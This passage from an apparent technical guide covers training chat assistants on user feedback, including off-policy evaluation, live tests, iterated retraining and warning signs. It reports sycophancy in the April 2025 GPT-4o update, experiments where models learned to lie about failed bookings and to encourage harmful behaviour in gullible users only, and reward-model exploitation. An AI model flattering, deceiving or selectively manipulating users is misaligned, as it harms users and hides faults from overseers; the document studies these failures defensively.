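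The ranking of methods also depended on the reward. In a second benchmark, on code fixes, learning features from the log worked well when the reward mostly reflected the size and focus of the fix. Methods that used logged outcomes directly did better when the weight on whether the fix worked was above about 0.25.

### What a small randomised share would buy

An operator who rules out exploration gives up a cheap way to answer many of these questions. Suppose the support assistant that always gave short answers, which 60% of users approve, now gives long answers to a randomly chosen share s of requests. A formula in Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, gives the variance of the importance-weighted estimate for a model that always answers long. With 10,000 requests and a true approval rate of 80%, it is

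(0.8 / s − 0.8²) / 10,000.

The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, and the approximate standard error with reweighting. The last two columns show the effect on users during logging if 80% or 20% of them approve of long answers. All the figures are for the case where every user gives feedback.

| Share given long answers | Standard error, plain | Standard error, reweighted | Extra approvals if 80% approve | Lost approvals if 20% approve |
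|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28 points | 13 points | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | 8.9 points | 4.0 points | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | 3.9 points | 1.8 points | 100 | 200 |
| 10% | 2.7 points | 1.3 points | 200 | 400 |

A 1% share would be enough to settle the question, because with reweighting the 20-point difference between the styles is about five standard errors. If users disliked long answers, the operator would lose about 40 approvals among 10,000 users in finding this out.

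Real feedback is scarcer. If 1% of requests get long answers and one user in a hundred leaves a rating, the operator would need a million requests to collect 100 ratings of long answers, and feedback selection bias would still affect those ratings. The operator could instead survey the users who got long answers and a random sample of those who got short ones.

A 1% share is far from the most precise design. Douglas and colleagues proved that estimates are least noisy when the logging system chooses each answer in proportion to the target policy's probability of giving it times the square root of its expected reward. If the target policy gives each style half the time, the logging system would give long answers to about 54% of requests. If the target policy always gives long answers, the logging system would too, which amounts to running the new model live. A live test is therefore better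 for evaluating one finished model, while a randomised share is more useful for building a log that can train and compare many later models.

When there are many options, the operator should randomise among plausible ones. In one of Douglas and colleagues' simulations, there were 10,000 items to recommend, and the target policy chose among ten highly rated ones. 1,000 rows of data collected by randomising among ten promising items were as informative as 100,000 rows collected by randomising among all the items. For an assistant, this suggests randomising among a few sensible styles and leaving out requests where a worse answer could do serious harm, though the estimates would then not apply to those requests.

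Comcast's assistant used such a policy for two weeks in 2019, with about 700,000 users. The uniformly random policy received 5% of traffic, and the one with odds set by type of customer received 10%. Another 25% went to a version of the production model that made a random choice 5% of the time, and 60% went to the ordinary production model. The uniformly random policy did worst at keeping customers from abandoning the assistant, which is a reason to keep its share small.

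## Releasing the model and training on its own log

Offline checks don't include users' reactions to the new model, so a careful operator releases it gradually. Staff or volunteers try it first, then a small random share of users, and finally everyone, while the operator keeps the old model available in case it needs to switch back. The operator can then train the next model on logs of the new model's interactions with users. Repeating this cycle can keep improving the assistant, but it can also make a small error in the feedback grow with every round.

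### The live test

A live test should randomise users, not single requests. Each answer in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, so someone whose model changed from turn to turn would be reacting to a mixture of models. Nie and colleagues tested new versions of Meta's AI characters by user. They typically gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and compared the two groups over seven days. They also added up each user's activity before calculating margins of error, because messages from the same person are not independent.

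Their two outcomes were breadth, the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and depth, the average activity of those who were active at all. Depth alone can mislead because it can fall even when nobody becomes less active. Suppose 50 of 100 users send 10 messages each, and a better model also attracts 10 more people who send 2 each. Depth then falls from 10 messages to 8.7.

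The signal used in training is the outcome most likely to rise, so a rise is weak evidence that the model is better. When Meta trained on hearts, for example, hearts rose while a helpfulness score fell. The operator also needs to measure outcomes that training didn't reward. For a support assistant, these could include the share of randomly surveyed users who say the answer solved their problem, the share of users who ask again or request a human agent, and the share who come back a month later. The number of messages would be a poor measure of success, since more messages may mean that the problem took longer to solve.

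The length of the test depends on how rare the outcome is. The operator needs about 9,300 survey replies from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 60% to 62%. If one message in a thousand gets a heart, the same chance of detecting a 10% relative rise requires about 1.6 million messages per group, even if the messages are independent. A million messages per group, the minimum in Meta's test of hearts, gives only about a 60% chance of detecting that rise.

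The test should last at least a full week, because people ask different things at weekends. The operator should fix its length in advance, since checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant gain will turn up many gains that aren't real. A week is too short to reveal slow harm or for the novelty of a new model to wear off, so the operator can leave a small random group on the old model for a month or more after the release.

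### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o passed a live test, but the company withdrew it within days. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a fuller one on 2 May.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

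OpenAI blamed the feedback signal only in part. It already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, and the update added another reward based on them. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" when combined. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. In its first account, OpenAI more broadly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It didn't claim in either account that the thumbs reward alone caused the problem, and it didn't report training the same update without that reward, which would have shown how much the reward contributed.

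The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention flattery. None of the release tests measured flattery, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

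The live test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's live tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Users who enjoy flattery will tend to raise all three. A larger test would have measured their enjoyment more precisely without revealing the fault.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, run opt-in trials before some releases, publish known limitations, and give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a launch on testers' judgment alone, even when live tests look good. This last change is probably the most valuable, because only it could have stopped the update before anyone knew what to measure.

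### Models that learned to manipulate their users

An experiment published before the GPT-4o update produced far worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it with KTO on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

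In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Only the model could see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence and approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. The model learned to give such answers within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

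The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else proper advice. A live test would easily miss this, because most users would see nothing wrong.

The defences gave mixed results. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity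 often didn't change, and when 2% of users were open to manipulation, they did not differ from the original model's.

These experiments show what training can produce if some users reward harmful answers. They don't measure how many real users do, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. The researchers also concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic.

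Later evidence from real users supports the premise. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which Claude might distort a user's judgment received more thumbs-ups than average. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude endorsed went on believing it, so their later ratings would not correct the error. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to distort the user's judgment. These results show that training on thumbs ratings could reward such behaviour, but not that it caused Claude to behave this way.

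### What a release adds to the log

If an operator never explores, releasing a new model provides the first real evidence about answers that the old model rarely or never gave. Suppose the support assistant gives long answers to 5% of requests and every user gives feedback. One round of training on approved answers raises that share to 6.6%. If the operator releases the new model, collects a new log and repeats the process, the odds of a long answer grow by a third each time. The share of long answers exceeds 50% in the 11th round and 95% in the 21st.

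Under this method, a style that never appears in the log keeps a probability of zero. Training against a reward model can introduce such a style based on a guess that users will like it, and users' reactions after the release then show whether the guess was right. Repeated rounds of offline training and release are therefore a slow form of exploration, limited to changes that training happened to favour.

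The log of a live test is especially useful because two models answer similar users during the same week. If half the users get a model that always gives short answers and half get one that gives long answers 28% of the time, a long answer has a propensity of 14% across the test. Strehl and colleagues proposed this averaging over model versions. It requires the versions to receive matching requests, which random assignment provides. The match is best for the first request of a conversation, since later requests depend on what each model said. To use this log, the operator must store each user's group.

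In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this cycle with small models. In each round, the current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model chose the better one in place of a person. They then trained a smaller reward model on these choices and trained the assistant using its scores as the reward.

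In the first round, heavy training pushed the assistant's true score, as judged by the large model, below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even under heavy training, because the small reward model's training data now included the kinds of answers that exploited it. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Training the reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best, and restarting the assistant from its original version each round was most reliable. When training continued from the latest version instead, an assistant that had learned to exploit the reward model did not recover.

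The simulation was favourable in one respect, because the same model supplied the feedback and defined the true score. New rounds can correct a reward model's bad guesses about unfamiliar answers but not biased ratings, since each new log contains the same bias.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

Nie and colleagues give the fullest account of repeated rounds of release and training in a real product. Meta built seven versions of its character models before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more afterwards, three to six weeks apart. The main reward came from paid annotators' comparisons, and users' signals played a minor role.

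The table shows the change in each live test relative to the current model, with statistically significant changes in bold. The last two columns show how often two reward models, one trained on user traffic and one on internal traffic, rated the new version's answers higher than its predecessor's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
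| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 (Sep 2024) | **+1.7%** | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 (Sep 2024) | **+2.1%** | **+3.8%** | 64% | 66% |
| 11 (Oct 2024) | **+4.5%** | **+18.2%** | 67% | 64% |
| 12 (Nov 2024) | +0.1% | **−2.9%** | 71% | 44% |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | **+2.1%** | **+19.4%** | 59% | 57% |
| 14 (Feb 2025) | **+8.8%** | **+11.2%** | 68% | 57% |
| 15 (Mar 2025) | +0.4% | **+5.0%** | 56% | 50% |

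Six of the eight versions improved both measures by Nie and colleagues' own figures, though they write that seven did. Only four improved both significantly. That is still a good record, but training on conversations doesn't account for all of it. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% and accounted for all of that version's gain. In version 10 the model began to create images without being asked, which they call the main reason for the improvement. The tests also measured only how much people used the characters, not whether they benefited.

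Version 12 was the clear failure. The team had trained it too hard against its reward model, so it set a 65% limit on predicted win rates. The researchers say that later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well. A wide gap between the two reward models seems a better warning of failure than a high predicted win rate, because the gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

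### How repetition makes errors grow

An error that does little harm in one round can grow over several. Suppose an assistant gives short and long answers equally often, and short ones satisfy 60% of users while long ones satisfy 80%. Satisfied users press thumbs-up on 2% of short answers and 1% of long ones. Then 10,000 short answers get 120 thumbs-ups and 10,000 long answers get 80, so each round of training on liked answers cuts the odds of a long answer by a third.

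After ten rounds, fewer than 2% of answers are long. Thumbs-ups have risen from 100 to 119 per 10,000 answers, while the share of satisfied users has fallen from 70% to 60%. The log also no longer contains enough evidence to correct the mistake, because 10,000 requests now produce only about 170 long answers, which receive one thumbs-up in total. Every step would have passed a live test that counted thumbs. The harm from the first step might not show up in a survey either, since satisfaction falls by only 2 points. The operator should therefore also compare each new model with one from several rounds earlier.

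To keep its training data varied, Meta removed near-duplicate requests and limited each character to 3% of the conversations. Some abilities still declined. Between versions 8 and 14, the score on a test of short programming tasks fell from 70% to 56%, while the score on school mathematics held steady. Few people ask a fictional character to write code, so the live tests did little to reveal this decline. A reward model that scored English responses higher had also helped produce a model that answered Hindi speakers in English, and the team had to collect extra comparisons to correct this.

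Repeated retraining also gives more chances to attackers like those Hilel and colleagues studied, who plant false information through their votes.

Users change as well. They learn which requests the assistant handles well and may stop making the others, so the log loses the cases that most need improvement. Such changes make successive logs hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated Claude conversations that could distort a user's judgment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users trusted the assistant more. Testing each model on a fixed set of requests and keeping a random group of users on an older model help separate these explanations.

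### A small model that retrained every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied repetition over a much longer period, with 127 simulated runs of up to a year. Most runs used a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as a shopping assistant. It attempted 30 purchases a day for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Its score on separate test purchases started at about 13 out of 100.

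| Who chose the training examples | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own check of the purchase | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself, given the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| A second model that often read polite thanks as approval | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three | – |
| A second model that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9 to 22 after 60 days, and still 0 in one |

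When the model judged its own work, it improved for about a week and then declined. The three collapses in the third row began on the first night, when the model trained on one to three failed attempts. In one of these attempts, the assistant bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left.

Stricter reading of the reactions kept most failures out of the training data, but it accepted only about two examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the shop's own check. Performance in those runs held up for two weeks and then declined, although at most 10% of their examples were failures. Kongsilp doesn't settle on a cause, but proposes limiting the shop's own check to two examples a day to test whether having too few examples explains the decline.

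Reading users' replies carefully can't help when the users don't know whether they got what they asked for. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the assistant had changed their booking correctly, and they often thanked it sincerely after a failure. As a result, 80% of the examples accepted for training were failures, and after training on them, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Even training on verified successes lowered its score, to 13%. Nearly three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks. The model improved on these but got worse at phone support, which it wasn't trained on.

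Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures in their training data ended with much lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives better evidence, since every run began at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a second model to read reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never accepted any examples.

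These results may exaggerate the danger for a large assistant. The shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, a skill that is easily gained and lost, and one bad example could make up most of a night's training data. Each night's model was also deployed the next morning even if its test score had just collapsed, whereas an operator who tests every version before release could have kept the previous one.

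### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The trained signal rises, but surveys and solved problems do not | Hold the release, reduce the weight of that signal, and read the answers whose scores rose most |
| Two reward models trained on different data disagree sharply about the new version | Go back to an earlier point in the training run and collect fresh ratings of the disputed answers |
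| Testers feel that something is wrong while the numbers look good | Delay the release until someone has identified the problem and built a test for it |
| The model gives different advice on the same request when the user seems dependent or easily led | Withdraw the version, and remove the ratings that rewarded such advice before retraining |
| Answers become more alike from round to round | Pool older logs with the new one, and limit near-duplicates and heavy users |
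| Scores fall on tasks or languages that are rare in the log | Add verified examples of them and report their results separately |
| Many positive reactions are polite thanks, or users can't check the result | Leave those rows out of training and check a sample of outcomes directly |
| A version does worse than one from several rounds earlier | Restore the better version, then retrain from the original model on the pooled data |
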